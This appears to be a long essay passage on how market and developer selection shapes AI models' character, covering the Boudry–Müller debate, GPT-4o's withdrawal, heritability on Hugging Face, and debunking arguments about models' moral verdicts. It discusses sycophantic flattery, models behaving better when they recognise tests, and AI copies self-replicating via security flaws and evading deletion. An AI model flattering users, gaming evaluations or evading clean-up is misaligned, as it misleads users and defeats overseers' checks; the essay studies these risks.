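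Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. AIs are domesticated in this sense, since people decide which models to develop, copy and release. Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated populations can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced vicious fighting dogs, and an army could breed lethal AIs while fully controlling their reproduction.

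The comparison with domestication is a good reply to the claim that competition by itself makes AIs hungry for power, but it is much less reassuring about flattery. Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that companies, regulators and consumers press for AIs that are obedient and helpful, even to the point of sycophancy. Domestication could therefore produce a moral fault by giving people what they want.

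Darwin described "unconscious selection", a category between deliberate breeding and natural selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. This category fits the market for AI models better than either of the other two. A customer who subscribes to the friendlier of two chatbots isn't trying to affect the character of next year's models, but may do so anyway.

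Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that works out how people are selecting it and hides its selfish aims. They reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the argument risks being circular. That is a fair answer to a claim about where selfishness comes from, but a test can also favour a bad model that has no hidden aims, such as one that has learned to behave better in situations that resemble tests.

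### The exchange in 2026

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry continued the debate in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. They discuss AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without anyone imposing it. This is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral AIs. Both sides of the debate agree that ecosystem scenarios are dangerous.

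They disagree about how near such a scenario is. One test case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version of it and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents the program picks to produce new versions.

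Müller and colleagues also think the comparison with animal and crop breeding is falsely reassuring. Breeders selected for fur, milk or larger ears of corn, none of which affected human control. Developers select AIs for intelligence, which could make them harder to control. Boudry answers that decades of selection for better chess programs have made none of them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so this is weak evidence about agents that write code and spend money.

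Another objection is that nobody controls the whole process. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a platform may then select for engagement, an attacker for offensive skill, and a hobbyist for something else. Boudry replies that thousands of people also bred crops and dogs independently, and that such varied preferences make it less likely that all AIs will end up alike. He accepts that people may breed harmful AIs, as tobacco companies designed addictive cigarettes, but attributes the harm to human intentions. He thereby largely concedes that competition can make models more manipulative.

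*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) argues that even deliberate breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge complex AIs only by their behaviour, and tests miss rare disasters. A simple calculation supports this. A model that fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks has a 90 per cent chance of completing 10,000 test tasks without a failure, so a developer choosing between it and a perfectly safe model would usually see no difference. In ten million real tasks, it would fail about 100 times.

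Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that selection acts only on surface behaviour, but says this was true of all breeding until recently. Boudry and Friederich had earlier noted that breeders selecting this way sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. A bad model could harm far more people than a bad potato variety, because one model may serve hundreds of millions of people at once.

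Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this ability. Copying would lead to evolution only if the copies also met Lewontin's conditions. If they did, imperfect attempts to remove them would select for those hardest to remove. Suppose one copy in 1,000 can evade a clean-up that deletes 99 per cent of the others. After one clean-up, evasive copies make up 9 per cent of the survivors, and after two, 91 per cent.

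Boudry expects an arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues go further and recommend that people keep absolute, centralised control of AI reproduction, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Such control is already impossible for models whose weights anyone can download.

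### Which premises are empirical

Whether a developer's choice counts as "natural" selection is a question about words, but other parts of the dispute depend on measurable facts. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings has no measurable boundary, so regulators can't tell when an AI has crossed it. They propose assessing how far the system around a model can evolve, as well as what the model can do.

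The appendix to Hendrycks's paper gives a version of Lewontin's conditions, adapted from Godfrey-Smith, that is useful for moral dispositions. It also requires that the trait itself be part of the reason some individuals leave more to later generations, and that the differences persist without a bias in how they develop.

A market would therefore select for flattery if models flattered at different rates, if flattery itself helped a model win customers or imitators, and if the winner's successors flattered more than other models. This last difference would have to come from more than developers pushing every new model in the same direction. The first condition is the easiest to establish, because deployed models vary widely in many traits, including how often they cooperated in Affonso's games. The other two require evidence from the market.

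### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu. In April it had withdrawn an especially flattering update to GPT-4o, but many people were still fond of the model's warm, talkative manner. Some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day, chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring the model back for subscribers, and OpenAI did so within a week. The company also said that it was making GPT-5 warmer and that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

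This is close to what Hendrycks predicted about charming AIs. It is also a counterexample to one of Boudry's claims. He writes that a deployed model has no stake in its own propagation, and quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's remark that selection in machine learning doesn't act on "whole systems facing survival pressures". GPT-4o was a whole system, and it stayed in service because people liked how it behaved. Differences in how long models survive are enough for selection to act, whether or not a model has a stake in surviving.

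Still, the case doesn't show that people wanted flattery, because several other things changed on the same day. GPT-5 tended to give shorter answers, the software meant to choose between its faster and slower versions malfunctioned, and subscribers faced new usage limits. Some people had also built their work or their fiction-writing around GPT-4o and wanted time to adapt.

The protesters were also a minority. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, it reported that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because non-paying users couldn't choose it. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who had the choice. Protest gives extra weight to people who care intensely, whereas an A/B test mostly measures the average user. A trait that a few people love and most barely notice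 could therefore survive because of protest, even if it had no effect on average retention.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o, but later models may have kept some of its manner. OpenAI said feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it gave users more ways to adjust ChatGPT's warmth. Such settings weaken competition between models over manner, because someone who wants a warmer chatbot no longer has to change models. With these settings, the people who most like flattery may also get the most of it.

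### What market shares can show

Market shares changed quickly in 2025. The web-traffic firm Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT's share of visits to AI chat sites fell from about 87 per cent in January 2025 to about 65 per cent in January 2026, while the share of Google's Gemini rose from about 6 to about 22 per cent. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated companies' spending on language models in its report *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. (Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, so its figures deserve some caution.)

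| Developer | Share of business spending, 2023 | Share of business spending, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |

Shifts like these can change how much flattery people encounter even if no model changes. Suppose, using invented rates, that ChatGPT flatters in 20 per cent of answers, Gemini in 10 per cent and all other chatbots in 15 per cent. The shift in web visits would have lowered the average rate from 19.1 to 17.2 per cent. The Price equation counts this 1.9-point fall in its covariance term, because the models that gained users flattered less.

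A model's candour can spread even if users chose the model for other reasons. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates this kind of selection with a child's toy that sorts balls through holes of different sizes. If the smallest balls happen to be green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small. Similarly, Gemini may have gained users because it came with Google's phones and search engine, or because people liked its image generator. Its manner would then have spread as a side effect, just as the toy selects green balls because of their size.

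The business figures also don't show whether buyers are rewarding reliability or skill alone. Anthropic gained much of its business from programming, where buyers can quickly see whether code works.

Business customers also seldom switch suppliers. In an earlier survey in 2025, Menlo found that 11 per cent of teams had changed suppliers in the previous year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Most new models therefore get their customers from the same supplier's older models, regardless of the new models' character. Even if every team that switched had chosen the most honest supplier, that supplier would have gained at most 11 per cent of customers that year.

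### How success is inherited

A popular model can influence later ones through money, training data, recipes or weights. Money has the least specific effect, because revenue pays for a larger training run without determining whether the next model is honest or flattering. A popular model's character persists only if its developer keeps the methods that produced it. Revenue from a warm chatbot could pay for a much colder successor, which is how users of GPT-4o described its replacement.

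Training data carry more of a model's character, and they can pass from one company to another, as they did for Olmo 3. Biologists use the term horizontal transmission for traits that pass between members of the same generation instead of from parents to offspring. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI developers borrow so much from one another that lines of descent mix and natural selection weakens.

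Imitation can also speed up change. Suppose that five developers' models flatter in 10 per cent of answers on average, that the market leader's model flatters in 16 per cent, and that each developer moves its next model halfway towards the leader's. The average rises to 13 per cent in one round, although no company has gone out of business. The differences between the models also halve, so later competition has less variation to act on. The rise would be the same even if the leader had succeeded only because of its low price, since imitators often can't tell which of its traits mattered. Hendrycks gives an example from social media, where competitors imitated TikTok's addictive short clips.

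Researchers can study descent directly in open-weight models, because people who upload models to the model-sharing site Hugging Face often state which model they started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these records to study the family trees of 1.86 million models. They compared traits recorded on each model's page, such as its licence, languages and documentation text. Models from the same family resembled one another more than unrelated models did, so the traits were heritable in Godfrey-Smith's sense.

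Two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, because each sibling would have its own errors. If a trait has two possible values and each child independently switches from the parent's value with probability *q*, a child matches its parent with probability 1 − *q*, and two siblings match with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². These probabilities are 80 and 68 per cent when *q* is 0.2, and 40 and 52 per cent when *q* is 0.6. Siblings match each other more often than they match the parent only when most children change in the same direction.

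Laufer and colleagues found several such trends. Descendants tended to have more permissive licences than their ancestors, sometimes in breach of the ancestor's terms. They were also more often limited to English and had shorter documentation. These changes reflect the habits of the people who fine-tune models, and would happen even if every model were equally popular. Hendrycks's conditions exclude this kind of bias.

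None of these traits is a moral disposition, and a model's page doesn't record how often it lies or flatters. A similar bias probably affects safety, though, since Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning made their models less safe even when the data was harmless. If that is typical, the descendants of a cautious open model will tend to be less cautious than their ancestor, even without competition. To measure selection, researchers would have to test parents and descendants for the same disposition and check whether the models with the most descendants differed from the rest.

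### Pressures in both directions

Consumers' taste for warmth is the better documented of the two pressures. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred sycophantic advisers, and the protests over GPT-4o show that some people will defend a model whose manner they like. But people can tire of an agreeable manner. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) mentions complaints that some models had become boringly careful and bland, and the ridicule Google received when its image generator produced ethnically diverse Vikings.

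The pressure towards restraint comes partly from scandal. Boudry notes that developers hurry to retrain a chatbot when it encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave his wife. He also cites the analyst Will Rinehart's argument that competition has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools, and that newer models score better on alignment tests. However, newer models may also be better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes their scores weaker evidence of alignment.

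Boudry and Friederich support their case with two older industries. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards. These examples refute the claim that competition always makes technology more dangerous, but they don't show that competition alone makes it safer. Boudry and Friederich also credit regulation, and Boudry gives public fear of radiation as a main reason for the nuclear industry's record.

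Airline passengers can also recognise a crash, whereas a person flattered by a chatbot may think it was fair, as some of Cheng's participants did, and so have nothing to complain about. Scandal therefore selects most strongly against visible and shocking faults, and a developer that loses customers over one threatening message may lose none over a million small instances of false praise.

Businesses and governments have different interests from private users. A company that uses a model to check contracts loses money if the model hides its mistakes, so it has a reason to pay for candour. The same company may want its sales chatbot to be less candid with customers. Boudry argues that even hostile governments have no use for AIs with aims of their own, since a state that builds killer robots doesn't want them to turn on it. This is a reason to expect selection for obedience to the buyer, but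 such obedience doesn't protect the people the buyer uses the model on.

### Why attribution is hard

The market provides very few independent observations. Suppose a researcher measured how often four large developers' models flatter users and compared the results with each developer's growth. With four data points, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. With ten developers, it would have to exceed 0.63.

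Even a significant correlation wouldn't establish the cause, because price, capability and distribution vary along with character. A simple statistical model needs data from at least five developers to estimate the separate effects of flattery and these three factors, and more than five to estimate the uncertainty in those estimates. Adding several years of data helps only somewhat, because a company's customers and methods carry over from one year to the next.

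A company's customers also influence how it trains its model. A company with many private subscribers may make its model friendlier to suit them. Friendliness and popularity would then be correlated even if friendliness had never attracted anyone.

Choices within one product avoid some of these problems. When ChatGPT's menu offered both GPT-4o and GPT-5, subscribers were choosing between two models from the same company at the same monthly price. But the models also differed in skill, and GPT-5 was the default. A developer could run a better test by randomly assigning users a warmer or a franker version of one model and tracking their subscriptions for a year. That would measure whether a model's manner wins customers, but a second study would be needed to find out whether that manner carries over to the next model.

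## What a selection history says about the standing of a model's values

Evidence that a warm manner wins customers and passes to later models would explain why warm models are common, but it wouldn't settle whether anyone should trust their moral verdicts. That depends on what a model's selection history explains about it, and on whether that history counts against its verdicts.

### What choosing a checkpoint explains

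In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober imagines a classroom that admits only children who read at third-grade level. The rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why Sam, one of the children, can. He could already do so before he was admitted, because of his lessons and whatever else taught him.

A developer that picks the most honest of eight checkpoints is in the same position as the school. Its choice explains why it released an honest model rather than one of the other seven. Training, not the choice, explains why that checkpoint is honest, because its weights were the same before the developer picked it. The right answer to "Why is the released model honest?" therefore depends on whether "the released model" means whichever model the developer released or this particular set of weights.

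In *What selection can and cannot explain*, Helgeson (2013) carefully states Sober's thesis that selection can't explain why an individual has the traits it has, rather than that same individual having different ones. The thesis is hard to deny for a single choice among finished checkpoints, but it is more controversial in biology, where selection in one generation affects who is born in the next.

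Karen Neander replied that Sober had considered only a single round of selection. In nature each round starts from the survivors of the last, so selection affects which variants arise later. An eye needs many changes, and most of the later ones are useful only to animals that already have the earlier ones. Selection makes the early changes common, so it is far more likely that some animal will have all the changes. Cumulative selection therefore helps explain how eyes came to exist, as well as why so many animals have them.

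Selection between training runs can make an unlikely combination of changes much more likely. Imagine that a model reliably admits its mistakes only after two lucky changes, the second building on the first, and that each has a one per cent chance of happening in any run. A developer that makes 200 separate runs has about a 2 per cent chance of getting both changes in one model. If it instead makes 100 runs, keeps a model with the first change and continues from its weights in 100 more, the chance is about 40 per cent, provided that the score it selects by can detect the first change. Selection raises the chance by determining which weights the second hundred runs start from, although it doesn't alter any model itself.

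Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, objects that Sober's argument relies on a flawed test of explanation. Roughly, the test asks whether the same individual would have had a different trait without selection. If an organism couldn't have had different parents, then changing which organisms survived could only have produced different organisms, not the same organism with different traits. What selection can explain would then depend on a metaphysical doctrine about identity, which Birch finds surprising. Developers can avoid this puzzle by asking why next year's product flatters users, since that question makes sense whichever training run the product comes from.

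Neander's reply therefore applies only where later variants build on earlier winners. Repeated rejection sampling and further training from a winning run are cumulative in this sense, and A/B tests and the market partly are. Best-of-n sampling isn't, and neither is choosing a checkpoint that no later model is trained from.

Rejection sampling also mixes the two kinds of explanation. The winning answers become training data, so the choice of answers helps explain the next model's weights. It is as if the school had used the best essays in the room to teach Sam.

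### Selection of a trait and selection for it

Sober uses a ball-sorting toy to distinguish selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. There is selection of flattery if flattering candidates survive more often than frank ones, for whatever reason. There is selection for flattery only if flattering causes candidates to survive. A correlated shift is selection of a trait without selection for it. Pilgrim and colleagues simulated a token market in which there was selection for short answers and selection of wrong ones.

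A list of winners and losers may not reveal which trait was selected for. If the most flattering checkpoints are also the best at mathematics, a mathematics benchmark and a panel of users who like flattery would pick the same ones. Selection can still be for one trait and not the other, because a causal claim also has implications for what would happen if somebody separated them, though some philosophers have argued that this is impossible when the traits always occur together. In Sober's toy, only the small balls are green, but painting a large ball green wouldn't help it through a small hole.

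Developers can run a similar test on a reward model by removing the praise from 200 answers and leaving everything else unchanged. If the ratings fall, the reward model selects for praise; otherwise, it was rewarding something that accompanied the praise. Cheng and colleagues did much the same with people, and their results suggest that user approval selects for endorsement of the user's conduct.

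The distinction helps predict whether a trait will keep spreading. If flattery merely accompanies mathematical skill, it should stop spreading once developers find candidates with the skill and without the flattery, but if users reward the flattery itself, it will keep its advantage in user tests.

A selection history is less helpful for judging whether a model's values deserve trust. If a developer gets honesty as a side effect of selecting for skill, or because honest models sell better, the developer hasn't asked whether honesty is right.

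### The debunking argument

*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) adapts a thought experiment from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have grounds for it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

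Evolution may have affected our moral beliefs in a similar way. Darwin remarked that if humans had evolved to be more like bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, developed this worry into an argument against moral realism. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out its structure, including an assumption (the third premise below) that debunkers often overlook:

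1. Our evolutionary history explains why we have the evaluative beliefs we have.
2. Evolution doesn't track evaluative truth.
3. Evaluative truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes.
4. Therefore, none of our evaluative beliefs is justified.

Street defends the second premise with a dilemma. Realists, who accept the third premise, have to say how natural selection relates to these independent truths. If they say there is no relation, then selection shaped our values without regard to moral truth, and it would take an extraordinary coincidence for most of them to be right. If they say selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths, they are making a scientific claim, and Street thinks a simpler one is better. Ancestors who felt that they should care for their children left more descendants whether or not the feeling was correct. On this account a moral judgement, like the reflex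 that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, links a situation to a response that helps the animal to reproduce.

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, replies that the three main objections to a tracking relation are flawed, so realists may be able to accept the second half of the dilemma. Street finds the sceptical conclusion so implausible that she rejects the third premise and holds that evaluative truth depends on our attitudes. Joyce accepts scepticism, but only about morality, and suggests that people could keep moral talk as a useful fiction.

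Street's argument seems to apply to chatbots too, with a selection score in place of evolution. A user describes a quarrel with her sister, and the chatbot tells her she was in the right. The company released this model because people came back to it, and people tend to come back to models that take their side. This explains the chatbot's reply without reference to whether the user was in the right, just as Street explains parental love without reference to whether children are valuable.

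It's unclear whether a chatbot has beliefs that could be justified. The argument doesn't need them if it is about whether the user should treat the chatbot's verdict as evidence that she was right. Read this way, it gives more reason to distrust a model's verdicts than its conduct. If a model admits its mistakes because honest models sell better, its users benefit just as much, but its approval of honesty is poor evidence that honesty is right. Kahane points out, though, that debunking a belief doesn't show that it is false.

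### Whether the argument needs selection

The baobab case involves no selection, since one person took one pill. Kahane's other examples include a belief that someone settled by tossing a coin, and a doting mother who would admire whatever her son did. He adds that if chance rather than adaptation produced some of our values, those values would be more open to debunking, because a random process is even more like a coin toss. A model whose moral verdicts result from a random seed is therefore no safer from debunking than one that users picked.

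Street also says that her dilemma isn't specific to Darwinian evolution. Any causal influence on our values would raise it, provided that the influence is extensive enough to support a sceptical conclusion if it is distorting, and that there is a better scientific explanation of it than the claim that it tracked the truth.

Ordinary training meets the first condition more easily than selection among finished models does, because training produces the candidates' dispositions. Natural selection could influence human values so heavily because it accumulated small differences over very many generations, but few developers repeat a choice more than a handful of times before changing the data and the recipe.

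Debunkers can test the second condition more easily for AI than for people. Street calls her evolutionary story speculative, and Kahane says the causal premise is extremely ambitious. A developer could test the corresponding claim about a model by retraining it with different ratings or checking how the discarded runs behaved.

Sober's thesis is another problem for anyone who relies on selection alone. Street accepts it in a note, saying that evolution can explain why certain evaluative tendencies are widespread but not why one person holds a particular view. If choosing a checkpoint doesn't explain why that checkpoint judges as it does, the first premise fails for it.

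Selection can still weaken evidence even when it doesn't change how any single verdict was formed. Kahane borrows an example from Tim Mulgan. Hedonism is the view that only pleasure matters, and philosophers generally agree that it is refuted by Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that could give people any pleasant experience they wanted. Many undergraduates aren't convinced, but few of those become professional philosophers. Even if graduate school changed nobody's mind, the agreement among philosophers would be weaker evidence against hedonism than it seems.

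Best-of-n sampling can do this to a single answer. A model might tell users they were right in 80 per cent of the quarrels where they were right and 30 per cent of those where they were wrong. If the two kinds of quarrel are equally common, a user who gets a supportive answer has a 73 per cent chance of having been right. If software instead draws four answers and shows a supportive one whenever there is one, users who were right get support 99.8 per cent of the time, and users who were wrong get it 76 per cent of the time. The chance that a user who gets a supportive answer was right then falls to 57 per cent.

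Criticism becomes more informative when it persists across repeated draws. A critical answer from a single draw gives odds of 3.5 to 1 that the user was wrong, but if all four of four draws are critical, the odds are about 150 to 1. Both calculations treat the draws as independent. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the effects would be smaller.

### Two models that flatter equally

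Suppose two models each side with the user in 20 per cent of the quarrels where the user was at fault. The first, the chosen model, comes from a company that made eight training runs and released the one whose test users came back most often. The second, the rated model, comes from a company that made a single run and used ratings from the same test users as a training reward. Different things would have happened to the two models in other circumstances.

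| What might have been different | The chosen model | The rated model |
|---|---|---|
| Users preferred frank answers | The same weights would exist and flatter as much, but the company would probably have released another run | The run would have ended with different weights and flattered less |
| Nobody collected data from users | The same weights would exist, with a one-in-eight chance of release | The run would have missed whatever flattery the ratings added |
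| Different verdicts were correct, but users' tastes were the same | No change | No change |

The models differ in the top two rows, which concern what explains the flattery, but not in the bottom row, which concerns whether the process tracks moral truth. We may be unable even to imagine some moral truths being different, but a researcher can still test for tracking by changing the facts of a quarrel. If the user admits to stealing from her sister and the model still takes her side, its verdict doesn't depend on what matters.

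The models also differ in how much of their flattery a debunker can attribute to users. With the spread and correlation assumed in the earlier checkpoint example, choosing the best of eight runs adds about 0.9 percentage points of flattery on average, less than a twentieth of the chosen model's 20 per cent rate. If the rated model flattered in 10 per cent of such quarrels before training on ratings, the ratings account for half of its flattery.

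This matters because Kahane requires more than an untrustworthy factor somewhere in a belief's history. That factor must also leave no room for a process that tracks the truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that doesn't discredit relativity. In *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, Kumar and May (2019) pose a similar dilemma for sweeping debunking arguments, in which either the suspect factor isn't a main basis of the belief, or it doesn't make the belief unjustified. A debunker who cites only the chosen model's retention faces the first problem, because being retained isn't a main basis of that model's beliefs.

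The debunker's best answer is to ask where the other 19 points came from. If the recipe already included training on user ratings, the chosen model has the same problem as the rated one. If the points came from the random seed, they came from chance, which is no better. The chosen model is better off only if it learned its moral verdicts from something that tracks moral truth. In that case, selection would have left what it learned in place, while training on ratings might have overwritten it.

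Pretraining is the obvious candidate. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested whether base models make sound moral judgements before assistant training. They used an algorithm that searches for a coherent set of labels without human supervision. On two moral benchmarks, its labels were more accurate than those of all the base models and chatbots they compared it with, and fine-tuning on them worked at least as well as fine-tuning on human labels. So post-training probably isn't the only source of a model's moral judgements. But the benchmarks measure accuracy against human judgement, and Street questions whether human judgement is reliable.

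The rated model's defenders can reply that ratings could carry moral information that retention lacks. Users rate a particular answer, and some will mark it down because it was unfair to the sister, while someone who returns to a chatbot may only have enjoyed the conversation. *Against Coercion* (2026), however, argues that training on human feedback teaches a model shortcuts to approval rather than a coherent ethics. Its main reason is that humanity has no agreed list of values to train on. Disagreement alone doesn't show that raters are insensitive to moral truth, though, since some of them could be right.

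The advantage comes from using ratings rather than retention, and it would be the same whether a company used them for selection or for training. Replacing training with selection doesn't in itself make the debunking argument stronger or weaker, but it does change how much of the flattery the argument can attribute to users' tastes. For a single choice among eight similar runs, that share is usually smaller.

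Either model may be able to give reasons for its verdicts. Street considers a similar defence of human values, on which reflection corrects them. She replies that we can assess a value judgement only by relying on other value judgements, so if evolution has contaminated all of them, the ones we rely on in reflection are contaminated too. Kahane distinguishes people who later find good reasons for a belief from people whose reasons came from the same suspect cause as the belief.

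*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) offers some evidence that models belong in the second group. On a scale of moral development where most human adults are at Stage 4, the models' explanations clustered at the highest stages, regardless of size or training. Some models gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices. The paper's hypothesis, "moral ventriloquism", is that alignment training teaches the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development behind it. The mismatch between reasons and choices is stronger evidence for this than the high-stage explanations alone, which could also come from good reasoning.

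A user needn't trust the model's sincerity if it gives her an argument she can check. If it points out that her sister had already apologised twice, she can consider whether that matters, regardless of where the point came from. Debunking the model's values by appeal to its selection history does the most damage to verdicts given without reasons, which she has to take on trust.

### Reviewers who discard dishonest runs

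Suppose reviewers read transcripts from eight runs and discard five of the runs for deceiving users, because they think deception wrongs people. Moral reasons then help explain why the company released an honest model.

*Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* supports treating this case differently. If recognising moral reasons helps to cause people's moral beliefs, an explanation of those beliefs that mentions only scientifically accessible causes is incomplete, as it would be for competent mathematical beliefs. Unlike natural selection, the reviewers have opinions about deception, and if anyone can recognise a good reason not to deceive, they can. Street would answer that realists must still show that independent moral truths help to explain the reviewers' opinions.

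The case for vindication doesn't require the surviving models to understand why honesty matters. If a factory discards every thermometer whose readings differ from a reliable standard, people can trust the ones that remain. Users could rely on the surviving models' honesty in the same way.

Still, Sober's point limits what the review can vindicate. The reviewers' reasons explain why the company released an honest model, but not why any of the three survivors is honest. One may have learned from unusually truthful data, while another may behave well only when it recognises a review. Reviewers also can't test every situation in which a model might deceive, so a model that passed may still deceive in an untested one, just as a thermometer that passed its tests between 0 and 40 degrees may be wrong at 200. If the company adds the reviewers' objections to its training data and repeats the process,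 their reasons then help explain the later models' honesty.

A sceptic can reply that evolution shaped the reviewers' values too. Dale and Saad imagine an engineer who, while building an AI, comes across misleading evidence that a sweeping debunking argument is sound. They think it would be wrong for her simply to align the AI with her values, even if those values are correct. Telling the AI to follow whatever moral theory is true doesn't avoid the problem, because choosing that instruction also rests on a value judgement.

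The reviewers' reliability limits how reliable the surviving runs can be. Suppose that the runs disagree about a moral question, and the reviewers keep only those that share their own view. The survivors will then be right about such questions exactly as often as the reviewers are, whether that is 80 per cent of the time or no better than chance. Whenever the reviewers are wrong, every survivor is wrong too, so a company that asked the survivors whether the review had gone well would learn almost nothing from their approval.

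But this only moves the question to the reviewers' moral judgement, without showing that their judgement is unreliable. The same doubt would apply if they had written training examples or brought up a child, so it is a doubt about human moral judgement in general. Kahane gives a reason not to take it to the extreme. Moral beliefs vary so much within and between cultures that evolution is very unlikely to explain all of them straightforwardly. If people can roughly tell which beliefs evolution influenced most, they should lower their confidence in those beliefs in proportion to that influence and keep some confidence in the rest.

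Honesty may not be among the values safest from debunking. Street lists the belief that we should treat well those who treat us well among those that evolution explains well, and a rule against deceiving people who cooperate with us could have a similar explanation. Kahane warns that if debunking works at all, it will require a more radical revision of our values than most debunkers expect. Dale and Saad add that the size of the error matters a great deal. If evolution has made our values slightly inexact, an AI that shared them would fall short of the ideal but might still behave tolerably well.

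The reviewers fare better if we give up the third premise, as Street does. On the constructivist view she uses as an example, what a person has reason to do depends on which of her value judgements would survive scrutiny in light of the others. Reviewers who compare cases and argue about them do some of that scrutiny. Returning to a chatbot involves none, and a user might disown her taste for flattery if she thought about it. A careful review can therefore track moral truth in the constructivist's sense even if user retention doesn't.

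On the same view, if a model is an agent with attitudes of its own, its reasons would depend on those attitudes. The awkward consequence is that a model that flattered people with perfect consistency might be making no mistake about its reasons. Its users would have different attitudes and could reject the model because of them.

A surviving model could also come across the debunking argument. Dale and Saad point out that an AI might change its values in response to such an argument, whether or not it is sound. A model that is honest because it judges honesty to be right could be more likely to change in this way than one that is honest out of habit. The reviewers could test this by telling each surviving model how the company chose it, giving it the argument to read, and repeating the honesty tests.
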